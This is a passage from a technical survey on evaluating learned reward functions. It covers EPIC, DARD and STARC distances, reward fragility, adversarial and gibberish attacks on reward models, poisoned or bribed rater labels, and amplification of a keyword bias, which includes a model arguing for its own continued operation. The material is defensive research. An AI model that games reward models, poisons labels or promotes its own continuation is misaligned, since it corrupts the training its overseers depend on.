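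Shang and colleagues also changed how accuracy counts errors. In reinforcement learning, an output that scores below the policy's current average usually becomes less likely, so ranking two such outputs in the wrong order may not matter. Some errors can help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the mediocre answer is much more common at the start, training may get stuck on it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores it at −1 avoids this delay.

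Their adjusted measure therefore counts a wrong ranking as correct if every rejected output scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but it could hide one kind of attack. Suppose an attacker wants to suppress honest criticism of a product and lowers the score of a good critical answer to −1. If the rejected answer scores 0 and the policy's average is 0.5, the adjusted measure counts the pair as correct, although training would make the good answer less likely. Ordinary accuracy with a trusted label would count the pair as an error.

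## Comparing learned rewards with one another

An evaluator without trusted labels can still compare learned rewards with one another. For example, the evaluator could train one reward model on labels from last year's raters and another on labels from this year's, or fit the same labels with two methods, and then measure how far apart the learned rewards are. The distance measure must reflect how the resulting policies would behave, because two reward functions can give very different scores and still lead to the same policy.

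### Different scores with the same best policy

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the obvious measure, the average squared difference between scores, can overstate or understate how much two rewards differ. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes the scores greatly but leaves every preference unchanged. The rewards $0.01R$ and $-0.01R$ give almost identical scores but opposite preferences.

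A less obvious change, called potential shaping, matters when behaviour takes many steps. The reward then belongs to a transition, in which an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and arrives in state $s'$. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Over the first two steps the additions sum to

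$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The middle state's $\Phi$ term cancels, and over a long run only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the addition changes every policy's return by the same amount. A reward function that rewards a robot only for reaching a goal can therefore have the same best policy as one that also rewards every step closer and penalizes every step away.

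For a language model that writes one answer per prompt, potential shaping just adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues also found this to be harmless. An evaluator can remove the constant by subtracting each prompt's average score over a shared set of answers. As noted earlier, the scale of the reward matters only when training includes a KL penalty.

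### How EPIC measures distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both kinds of change, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step removes potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard, or canonical, form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

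$S$ and $S'$ are drawn independently from a chosen distribution over states, and $A$ from one over actions. Shaping that raises $\Phi(s)$ by 1 lowers the reward for every move out of $s$ by 1. The term $-R(s,A,S')$ subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, which adds the 1 back. The term $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ cancels the effect of $\Phi(s')$ in the same way, and the last term cancels the constant that remains.

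The second step evaluates both canonical rewards on transitions from a coverage distribution, which the evaluator chooses, and computes their Pearson correlation $\rho$. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation ignores scale, so the distance between equivalent rewards is 0. It is about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A small distance requires a very high correlation, since even a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

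EPIC can distinguish rewards that look the same when an evaluator trains a policy on each. Gleave and colleagues compared two such rewards on a grid of nine cells. Both rewards have the same best route if every move succeeds, so policies trained under that condition would behave identically. If the agent sometimes slips, however, one of the rewards makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

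The distance also limits regret. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for the two rewards and $G_A$ is the total discounted reward according to $R_A$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the reward. Neither of the two policies may make any transition more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, so $K$ reflects how well that distribution matches the policies. If $R_A$ is the true reward, the left side is the regret from optimising $R_B$ instead.

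The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K = 1$ and a reward of size 1, it equals 1,600 times the distance. If every individual reward is between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 200, so the bound is informative only below a distance of 0.125. $K$ is usually much larger than 1. For uniform coverage of nine states and five actions, the guaranteed value of $K$ is $9^2 \times 5 = 405$.

### Small error and large regret

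Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, then trained new policies on each and scored those policies with the true reward. Two of the learned rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations.

| Reward | Distance on random behaviour | Distance on mixed random and expert behaviour | True return of a new policy |
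|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from numerical scores | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distance predicts the return well for the four learned rewards. The researchers designed the last reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random behaviour seldom reaches that spot, so when the distance is measured on random behaviour, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. A policy trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward.

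The same thing can happen to a reward model for text. Suppose the model scores all outputs correctly except for one bad type, which makes up one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers. It overrates this type by 10 points and ranks it above everything else. Its average error is only 0.01 points, and it ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-4 would return a bad output 0.4% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time. For a fixed $N$, the chance is never more than $N$ times the type's share of the answers, so a small enough error limits the damage. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty has no comparable limit, and a policy could end up writing almost only such outputs.

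Low error on the training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee low regret. The general reason, according to Skalse and colleagues, is that a test set measures accuracy on one distribution of behaviour, and optimising the reward necessarily produces another. An attacker could exploit this by corrupting the reward only for outputs that rarely appear in the evaluator's sample. The mixed behaviour in the table exposed Mirage's error because it often went around the wall and then strayed from the goal. An evaluator who doesn't know where the error is may not choose a distribution that covers it.

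### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it often compares rewards on impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), by Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward was never trained on such a move and may assign it any value. EPIC includes these moves because they might be possible in another environment, but for learned rewards the arbitrary values can dominate the result.

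Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of what can follow each state and action. In a simulation where an agent avoids bouncing balls, the researchers built a reward that was equivalent to the true reward on possible moves and random on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. In a robot-arm task, training on one learned reward produced a return of 82.3 and training on another produced 32.8. Under EPIC, the worse reward was slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the better one. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one, though such a small difference barely indicates how much worse the second policy was.

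DARD works poorly when neighbouring moves have nearly the same reward, because it then mostly measures noise. It also has no regret bound, and its value can still depend on the rewards assigned to some impossible moves.

Skalse and colleagues also criticise EPIC's regret bound because it measures loss relative to the size of the reward function. If the worst possible policy earns 10.0 and the best earns 10.1, a loss of 0.1 is the largest possible, however large the individual rewards are. Their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), measures loss relative to the range between the best and worst policies.

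A STARC distance takes three steps. It puts each reward into canonical form, divides it by its size, and measures the distance between the results. The canonical form removes potential shaping and one further irrelevant difference. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each has the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, so the choice between them never affects which policy is better. One suitable canonical form is

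$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a possible next state and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total future reward that some fixed policy $\pi$, such as random behaviour, expects from state $s$.

Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy under $R_1$. Whenever $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, every STARC distance $d$ satisfies

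$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\; d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$ that depends on the environment. This covers any change that looks like an improvement under $R_2$, including partial optimisation, whereas Gleave and colleagues stated their bound only for the best policies. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, in environments with finitely many states and actions. EPIC has no such lower bound, because it can put two rewards apart even when they rank all policies identically.

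To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same measures of size and distance. Another choice of these measures raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and a poor choice lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. The experiment measured regret only between optimal policies, so it tests less than the worst case that the theorems cover. An attacker would also choose less typical rewards than these random ones.

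### Distances when nobody has the true reward

All of these experiments measured the distance to a known truth. Without one, an evaluator can use the triangle inequality, which holds for all three distances. For two learned rewards and a true reward $R^*$,

$$d(R_1,R_2) \;\le\; d(R_1,R^*) + d(R^*,R_2).$$

If two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, at least one of them must be 0.2 or more from the true reward $R^*$. This bound holds even if no one knows $R^*$, and it requires no assumption about how the raters behaved. But it doesn't show which reward is wrong. One could be perfect and the other 0.4 away, or both could be 0.2 away in opposite directions. The bound also assumes that both rewards are estimates of the same $R^*$. If they come from groups of raters who want different things, each could be right about its own group.

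Agreement between learned rewards does not guarantee that they are correct, because two identical rewards can be any distance from the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by distance and argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, since several methods arrived at a similar result. This argument is reasonable when the methods make independent errors, but methods that learn from the same corrupted labels can form a tight cluster around the reward the attacker wanted. In the experiments of Hosseini and colleagues, runs that started from zero consistently learned the reversed reward when most raters were hostile, so comparing those runs would not have exposed the mistake.

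The argument from disagreement also depends on accurate distance measurements. In a robot-arm simulation, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the correct distance was 0. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which always increases the total because the calculation uses absolute values. By the triangle inequality, that estimate would imply that at least one of the two rewards was at least 0.45 from the true reward, although both were equivalent to it. An evaluator could check for this error by first measuring the distance between a learned reward and a shaped copy of it.

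Averaging can hide a targeted attack. If two rewards agree everywhere except on a share $s$ of the transitions, where one is the reverse of the other, and the rewards on those transitions are otherwise typical, their correlation is $1 - 2s$ and the EPIC distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-(1-2s)}{2}} = \sqrt{s}.$$

Reversing 5% gives a distance of 0.22, which an evaluator would probably notice. Reversing 0.1% gives 0.03, which is less than the distance between the true reward and either of the two well-learned rewards in the maze, measured on random behaviour. The distance would be 1 if it were measured on the attacked slice alone. Calculating a separate distance for each subject would therefore be more sensitive than a single average, if one of the subjects matches the slice.

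These distances can also measure manipulation resistance. An evaluator can train one reward on the original labels and another on a copy with planted flips, and use the distance between the two rewards as the $d$ in the earlier definition. The evaluator then knows that the flips caused any difference beyond ordinary variation between training runs.

### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

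Another check needs only one learned reward. In many reward-learning systems, a policy trains alongside the reward and produces the behaviour that raters compare. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch. If the reward describes the task correctly, the new policy should do about as well as the original.

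They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with synthetic Bradley–Terry labels based on the true reward. The original policy performed better when they increased its training steps during reward learning from 1 million up to 8 million. However, new policies trained on the frozen rewards did worse as the number of those steps increased, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same.

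McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happens because a policy with a large budget soon behaves well, so most of the comparisons are between two good clips. The reward model then learns little about bad behaviour or how to get from bad to good, and a new policy starts out behaving badly. They found no significant effect of the budget in their small grid environments, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The two AIRL rewards in the maze failed in the same way. The policies trained alongside them earned −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible, but new policies trained on those rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7.

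In a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them, the original policies rarely visited the other room. The learned reward there was mostly a guess, and it was sometimes higher than anywhere the agent had been. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. Averaging five networks, each trained on a resampled version of the data, reduced these spurious peaks. All new policies then did at least as well as the originals, whose performance hardly changed. An evaluator who tested only the original policy would therefore have seen no benefit from averaging.

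McKinney and colleagues scored the policies with the true reward, but a developer could run part of the test without it. If a new policy trained on the same reward behaves very differently from the original, the original's good behaviour is poor evidence that the reward is right. But the test would miss an attack that the reward model learned well. If the reward consistently favours one company's products, for example, a second policy would learn to promote them just as reliably as the first.

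### Searching for outputs that reward models dispute

Comparing reward models on ordinary outputs reveals little about errors that appear only under optimisation. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore search for unusual outputs on which two reward models disagree. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that a target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and a second model $R_2$ scores poorly. It maximises

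$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

among answers that $R_1$ rates above the starting model's average for the prompt, with $\lambda$ usually greater than 1. Without that condition, the search could succeed by finding answers that both models dislike to different degrees.

The researchers attacked three leading reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four human annotators judged 50 attacks per method, without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged a larger set.

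| Reward model attacked | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

By comparison, training a policy for too long against each reward model succeeded in 18% to 24% of cases, according to the human judges. The Skywork model wrongly gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. In the second row, the Llama judge confirmed far fewer attacks than people did. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the same outputs may also mislead LLM judges, which would make the attacks look less successful than they were.

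Attacks on one reward model mostly failed against the others. This is encouraging for methods that compare models, but it is partly a result of the search, which rewards answers that a second model scores low.

Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same labels from a gold reward model, but with the data in a different order. Disagreement between the two models was a useful sign of poor quality only on answers from an adversarial search, where its correlation with the gold score was −0.70. On ordinary answers the correlation was −0.05, so penalising disagreement on all outputs would mostly add noise to ordinary training.

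The researchers then added about 1,000 of the adversarial answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer that they marked as preferred, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. In the test with a gold reward model, the best score reached during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the researchers could not have detected the gain in stability from that benchmark alone. Adding many more adversarial answers made the policies worse, possibly because the answers were too similar. The procedure took three times as much computing time as ordinary RLHF.

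### Strange outputs and corrupted raters

Reward models can also give high scores to text that no reader would mistake for an answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text that scores highly, using only the target model's scores as feedback. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. In two versions of the search, 97.6% and 100% of the resulting texts scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. The average scores were 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5. Random strings averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the model doesn't simply reward unfamiliar text. A similar model built on Qwen was almost as vulnerable, with success rates of 97.9% and 92.9%.

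The search had no KL penalty, so it could move arbitrarily far from normal language. Ordinary RLHF has a penalty and may never reach such text. The result is still a serious reason for caution about judging a reward model by benchmark accuracy, because this model ranked at the top despite its weakness.

A reward model trained on honest raters' labels can still give gibberish a high score, because the raters never compared gibberish with anything. A model trained on bribed raters' labels might reject every meaningless string but give its highest scores to fluent, sensible answers that favor a sponsor's product. Developers can fix the first problem without knowing the true reward, since everyone agrees that gibberish is worse than an answer. The sponsored answers are harder to label, because an honest rater might also prefer that product.

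Adv-RM could find corrupted preferences only if the attacker had more control over the labels used to train one of its two reward models than over those used to train the other. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses outputs that all its reward models wrongly rate highly. Two models that differ only in random seed and are trained on the same poisoned dataset are likely to share this kind of error.

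Using separate datasets avoids this but creates a different risk, because Adv-RM always marks the disputed answer as the worse one. Suppose the target was trained on honest ratings and the second model on ratings from people a company paid to reject criticism of its product. The target would give a well-founded critical answer a high score, and the second model would give it a very low one. The search would count that answer as a successful attack, and the next round of training would train the target to score it low.

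## A bias that rises together with measured quality

Reward learning can go wrong even when every rater is honest and every label is correct, because a comparison records which answer won but not why. If the better answers also share an unwanted habit, the labels favour both the quality and the habit. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied the effect of learning from such labels in *Alignment Tampering*. They had no true reward to score the results with, so they measured a win rate, which rose as the habit spread.

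### Correct labels that favour a keyword

The researchers used a language model whose good answers often contained the word "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and whose answers without the word were usually worse. This link between the word and answer quality was strongest on prompts that contained a certain common phrase. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the top and bottom answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

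The keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 41.2% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. So when just one answer contained the keyword, that answer won 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 tended to disfavor the keyword itself. Between answers with similar content, it chose the one without the keyword in 79.4% of cases. But a reward model that always chose the answer with the keyword, and guessed when both or neither had it, would still rank about 71% of the pairs correctly.

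The reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the keyword. On new pairs with similar content, it gave the version with "AI" the higher score 76.9% of the time. Optimisation then raised the bias rate, which is the share of answers containing the keyword, from 0.19 to 1.00 under both PPO and DPO. Under best-of-N, the bias rate rose from 0.20 with one sample to 0.60 with 16. GPT-4.1 also compared the new answers with the starting model's, and the new answers' win rate rose along with the bias rate.

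Best-of-N also amplified all nine of the other biases that Hahm and colleagues tried, including promotion of Tesla, praise of militarism and arguments for the model's own continued operation. The bias rate rose from 11.0% to 33.2% even when the answers with the keyword were only slightly better than the others, but it did not rise when they were no better.

The researchers combined ordinary HH-RLHF data with pairs in which only the preferred answer had the keyword, at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. A 5% share was enough for best-of-N to amplify the bias about as much as it did with the original affected dataset.

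Defences against false labels can do little here, because most of the recorded winners are better answers. R3M, for example, does not correct a label when the winner already scores far enough above the loser.

### Unbiased reward models still select the bias

Replacing the reward model does not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tested four independent reward models. These gave the keyword version the higher score in only 13% to 30% of pairs with similar content, but best-of-N with each still raised the bias rate.

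The scores from one of them, a Skywork model, show why. When the content was similar, adding the keyword lowered the average score by 4.5 points. But among the answers that the biased model wrote, those with the keyword scored 31 points higher on average, because their better quality far outweighed the penalty for the keyword.

Suppose a share $p$ of the answers carry a bias and every biased answer beats every unbiased one. The chance that best-of-N returns a biased answer is then

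$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

In a version of the experiment that didn't depend on a special phrase, 45.4% of single answers contained the keyword. The formula predicts 70% for best-of-2 and 91% for best-of-4, but Hahm and colleagues measured 65.0% and 81.6%. For best-of-16, they measured 97.2%.

An evaluator who tested the four independent reward models only on pairs with similar content would therefore have approved them. A biased reward model can also increase bias in a model that started with no link between quality and the keyword. After PPO with reward models trained on the affected pairs, the bias rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one such model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another.

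The underlying problem is that good answers without the keyword were scarce, so the comparisons contained little information about how much of each win came from quality. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a relevant condition called latent positivity, which requires the data to include every combination of the factors that a learner has to separate.

### Why the win rate goes up

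*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where an accurate reward model leads to a bad policy. Judging the finished policy should reveal this failure, but in this experiment the policy also looked better to the judge.

Suppose half of a starting model's answers are good and biased, and the other half are poor and unbiased. After training, the model gives only good, biased answers. It ties with the starting model half the time and beats it the other half, so its win rate is 0.75, counting ties as half a win. A policy that wrote equally good answers without the bias would also score 0.75 if the judge ignored the bias. If the judge preferred the unbiased version of a good answer 79.4% of the time, as GPT-4.1 did, that policy would score about 0.90. But the evaluator doesn't have that policy for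 comparison, so 0.75 looks like a clear success.

A rise in measured quality may be a real improvement even when the bias rises with it. Suppose a good answer is worth 10, a poor one is worth 0, and the bias subtracts 3. Training raises the average true reward from 3.5 to 7, and the regret is 3 because a good answer without the bias would be worth 10. If the bias subtracts 12 instead, training lowers the average from −1 to −2. A judge who looked only at helpfulness and accuracy would report a win rate of 0.75 in both cases.

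A win rate can replace the true reward only if the judge weighs the bias as the intended people would. Weighing it that way is especially hard when the harm comes from repetition. One mention of Tesla in an answer about commuting is trivial, but a mention in every such answer amounts to an advertising campaign. A judge who sees two answers at a time cannot tell whether a mention is isolated or repeated across answers.

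### Searching for a bias without knowing its name

Hahm and colleagues could plot the bias rate because they had chosen the keyword. An evaluator who doesn't know the keyword could start by comparing word frequencies before and after training. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) made this comparison by having the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the instruction-tuned version used it 51.4 times.

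The same count would easily catch a keyword that spreads from a fifth of answers to every answer. But Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more often, including "radar", which probably appeared because a few abstracts were about radar. An evaluator would have to decide which of these words mattered. Word counts could also miss propaganda that the model phrases differently each time.

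Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, search for differences in meaning instead. Their method has three steps:

1. It represents each answer as a list of numbers, subtracts one answer's list from the other's, and trains a small network to explain the result with a few of 32 recurring features.
2. A language model describes each feature in words, and a second one checks the description on other pairs.
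3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

Across seven datasets, the features captured about two thirds of the predictive signal that a trained reward model found. In votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, the method found that refusing the request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, though nobody had specified refusals in advance. Some of the features it found occurred in only 4% of a dataset, so it would probably find a keyword that separates the answers in 41% of pairs.

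Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not cause the raters' choices. Their method would correctly show that the keyword predicts winning, but not whether raters like it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations of a reward model's scores and tests them with counterfactuals. It found six candidate biases from 50 pairs of answers. *UNMASK* (2026) rediscovered preferences for certain lengths and formats in RewardBench 2 without specifying them in advance. Those biases were already well known, so the result is weak evidence that the method would find an unfamiliar one.

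The search also has to cover the optimised policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts the policy toward another bias. This holds even if the evaluator knows every answer's true reward. In their experiment, a length penalty shortened a model's answers, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

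Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring changes in several features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, on the optimised policy's own outputs. None of the 30 published works on bias mitigation they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded. But their advice helps only if the evaluator's list includes the unwanted feature. Hahm and colleagues already measured the win rate on the optimised policy's outputs, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well would not have revealed the keyword. Blind audits, in which the auditors don't know what bias to look for, could measure how often auditors find it.

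### A test for two kinds of answer

Hahm and colleagues propose a test that the evaluator can run without naming the bias. If a model answers a prompt in either a good, biased way or a poor, unbiased way, its answers should form two groups with different rewards. For each prompt, they sampled 512 answers and recorded a language model's internal representation of each one. They used half of the answers to find the direction that best separated high rewards from low ones, then checked whether the other half were distributed with more than one peak along that direction.

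The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and 2 for a baseline model. It clearly distinguished the two models but was less reliable for individual prompts. Its AUROC was 0.74, so a random prompt with the special phrase ranked above a random prompt without it 74% of the time.

The paper gives a false positive rate of 56%. This is one minus the reported precision of 0.44, so it seems to be the share of flagged prompts that were false alarms (28 of 50). The test also found 56% of the prompts with the phrase, which implies that about 39 of the 200 prompts contained it. The false positive rate is usually defined as the share of prompts without the phrase that were flagged, which would be about 17% here (28 of 161).

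Hahm and colleagues suggest that the flagged prompts can also reveal the phrase that triggers the bias. The phrase was the most common two-word sequence in those prompts, appearing 28 times, but "of the" appeared 27 times, so an evaluator who didn't already know the phrase would have had little reason to pick it out.

Answers can also fall into two groups for a harmless reason. For example, a model could refuse a request half the time and answer it well the other half. The test could also miss a bias that increases gradually with quality. It could miss a bias that is already present in almost every answer too, so an evaluator would need to run the test before training had removed the unbiased answers.

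### What the mitigations cost

Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist misleading features. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer the reward model retains. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds training pairs in which the rejected answer comes from a different prompt, so that features unrelated to the prompt appear in both preferred and rejected answers.

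| Reward model | Favoured the keyword when content was similar | Highest bias rate under PPO | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| WARM | 96.8% | 1.00 | above 0.9 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A win rate of 0.5 would mean no improvement on the starting model, so InfoRM and RRM limited the bias but also lost much of the gain in quality. A developer choosing among the three by win rate would pick WARM, which produced the most bias. InfoRM favoured the keyword 87.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the ordinary reward model. Its lower bias rate under PPO may therefore be because the policy changed less overall, rather than because InfoRM had separated quality from the keyword. Under best-of-N, the bias rate and the win rate rose together for all three.

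The researchers also retrained the reward model over several rounds. In each round, the best policy so far answered 2,560 new prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, and the researchers added the new pairs to the old ones. They then trained a new reward model on all the pairs and used it to train the original policy again. The bias rate rose about as fast as before in rounds two and three, more slowly in round four, and much less in round five. By then, the win rate was also improving more slowly.

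By round five, both answers contained the keyword in 64.5% of pairs, up from 3.1%. These pairs could teach the reward model about quality without rewarding the keyword. But when only one answer had the keyword, it still won more than 99% of the time. The best policies put "AI" in nearly every answer, so retraining on their outputs added very few good answers that lacked the keyword. A developer could have someone write such answers, but the developer would first need to know which habit to leave out.

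### An LLM judge and twenty people

GPT-4.1 labelled the preference pairs and also judged the win rate, so any mistake in its preferences could affect both. Hahm and colleagues compared its rankings with those of other language models. Its rank correlation with Gemini 3 Pro was 0.48, so the two models ordered about 74% of answer pairs the same way. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with GPT-4.1 99.8% of the time on the pairs that drove the effect, in which GPT-4.1 ranked a biased answer first and an unbiased one last.

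Agreement between LLM judges is limited evidence of what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and LLM evaluators often favoured superficial features in ways that people did not. For reward models, the mismatch with human judgements exceeded 50% on vague answers and answers full of jargon.

To test whether the labels reflected a quirk of GPT-4.1, Hahm and colleagues also surveyed 20 people on Prolific, who each judged 50 prompts, picking the best and worst of four answers. In 36.1% of the 993 usable responses, the best answer had the keyword and the worst did not, and in 1.3% the reverse was true. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 41.2% and 0.12%. People would evidently have produced a similarly skewed dataset.

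The survey doesn't fully replace the judge, because the researchers didn't train a policy on the human labels or ask people to compare the final policies. The survey also concerned a harmless keyword, and people might be less willing to overlook sexist propaganda in an otherwise helpful answer.

### Does ordinary training create the same link?

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Their main experiment used an unusually large quality gap, since many of the unbiased answers were unhelpful or even harmful. The version with a slight gap is more realistic but also engineered.

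Juzek and Ward provide some evidence of a weaker link that nobody planned. They showed people pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one of which used more of the words that the tuned Llama model favours. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the abstract with more of these words. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward difference of only $\ln(0.524/0.476) \approx 0.096$. But the exact solution to the usual training objective multiplies the odds of the favoured version by

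$$e^{0.096/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the price of drifting from the starting model. That is a factor of 2.6 for $\beta = 0.1$ and about 120 for $\beta = 0.02$, so a preference too slight for any rater to notice could noticeably change a model's style. This calculation assumes that the reward model learns the preference exactly and that training reaches the optimum. The abstracts may also have differed in other ways, and in pairs where the favoured words included "nuanced", people preferred the other abstract.

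OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored outputs higher when they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used the Nerdy personality, but they contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality, and outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5.

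OpenAI counted the word "goblin" only after users complained about the model's manner and a researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be checked. No falling evaluation score had alerted the company. The case differs from Hahm and colleagues' experiment because the reward directly favoured the creature words, and OpenAI does not attribute this to human raters who preferred better answers. But it confirms that a reward for one quality can spread an unrelated habit in a deployed model. People noticed the goblins because they were odd, but a slight preference for one brand of car could pass for ordinary advice.

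## Scoring raters and models by how well they predict each other

An evaluator can also judge the raters before anyone fits a reward to their labels. Peer prediction is a family of rules that score each rater by how informative their answers are about other raters' answers, without an answer key or a reward model. Honest raters' judgements tend to be related because they look at the same outputs, whereas a rater who guesses gives answers unrelated to the others'.

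Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 as a way to reward honest feedback that nobody could verify. Their rule required the organiser to know in advance how closely people's observations were related. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh removed this requirement by giving each person many similar yes/no questions. In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues extended the approach to questions with more than two answers, with a rule called correlated agreement. Zhang and colleagues describe both of these later steps in their study of raters who copy language models.

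### Why agreement alone is not enough

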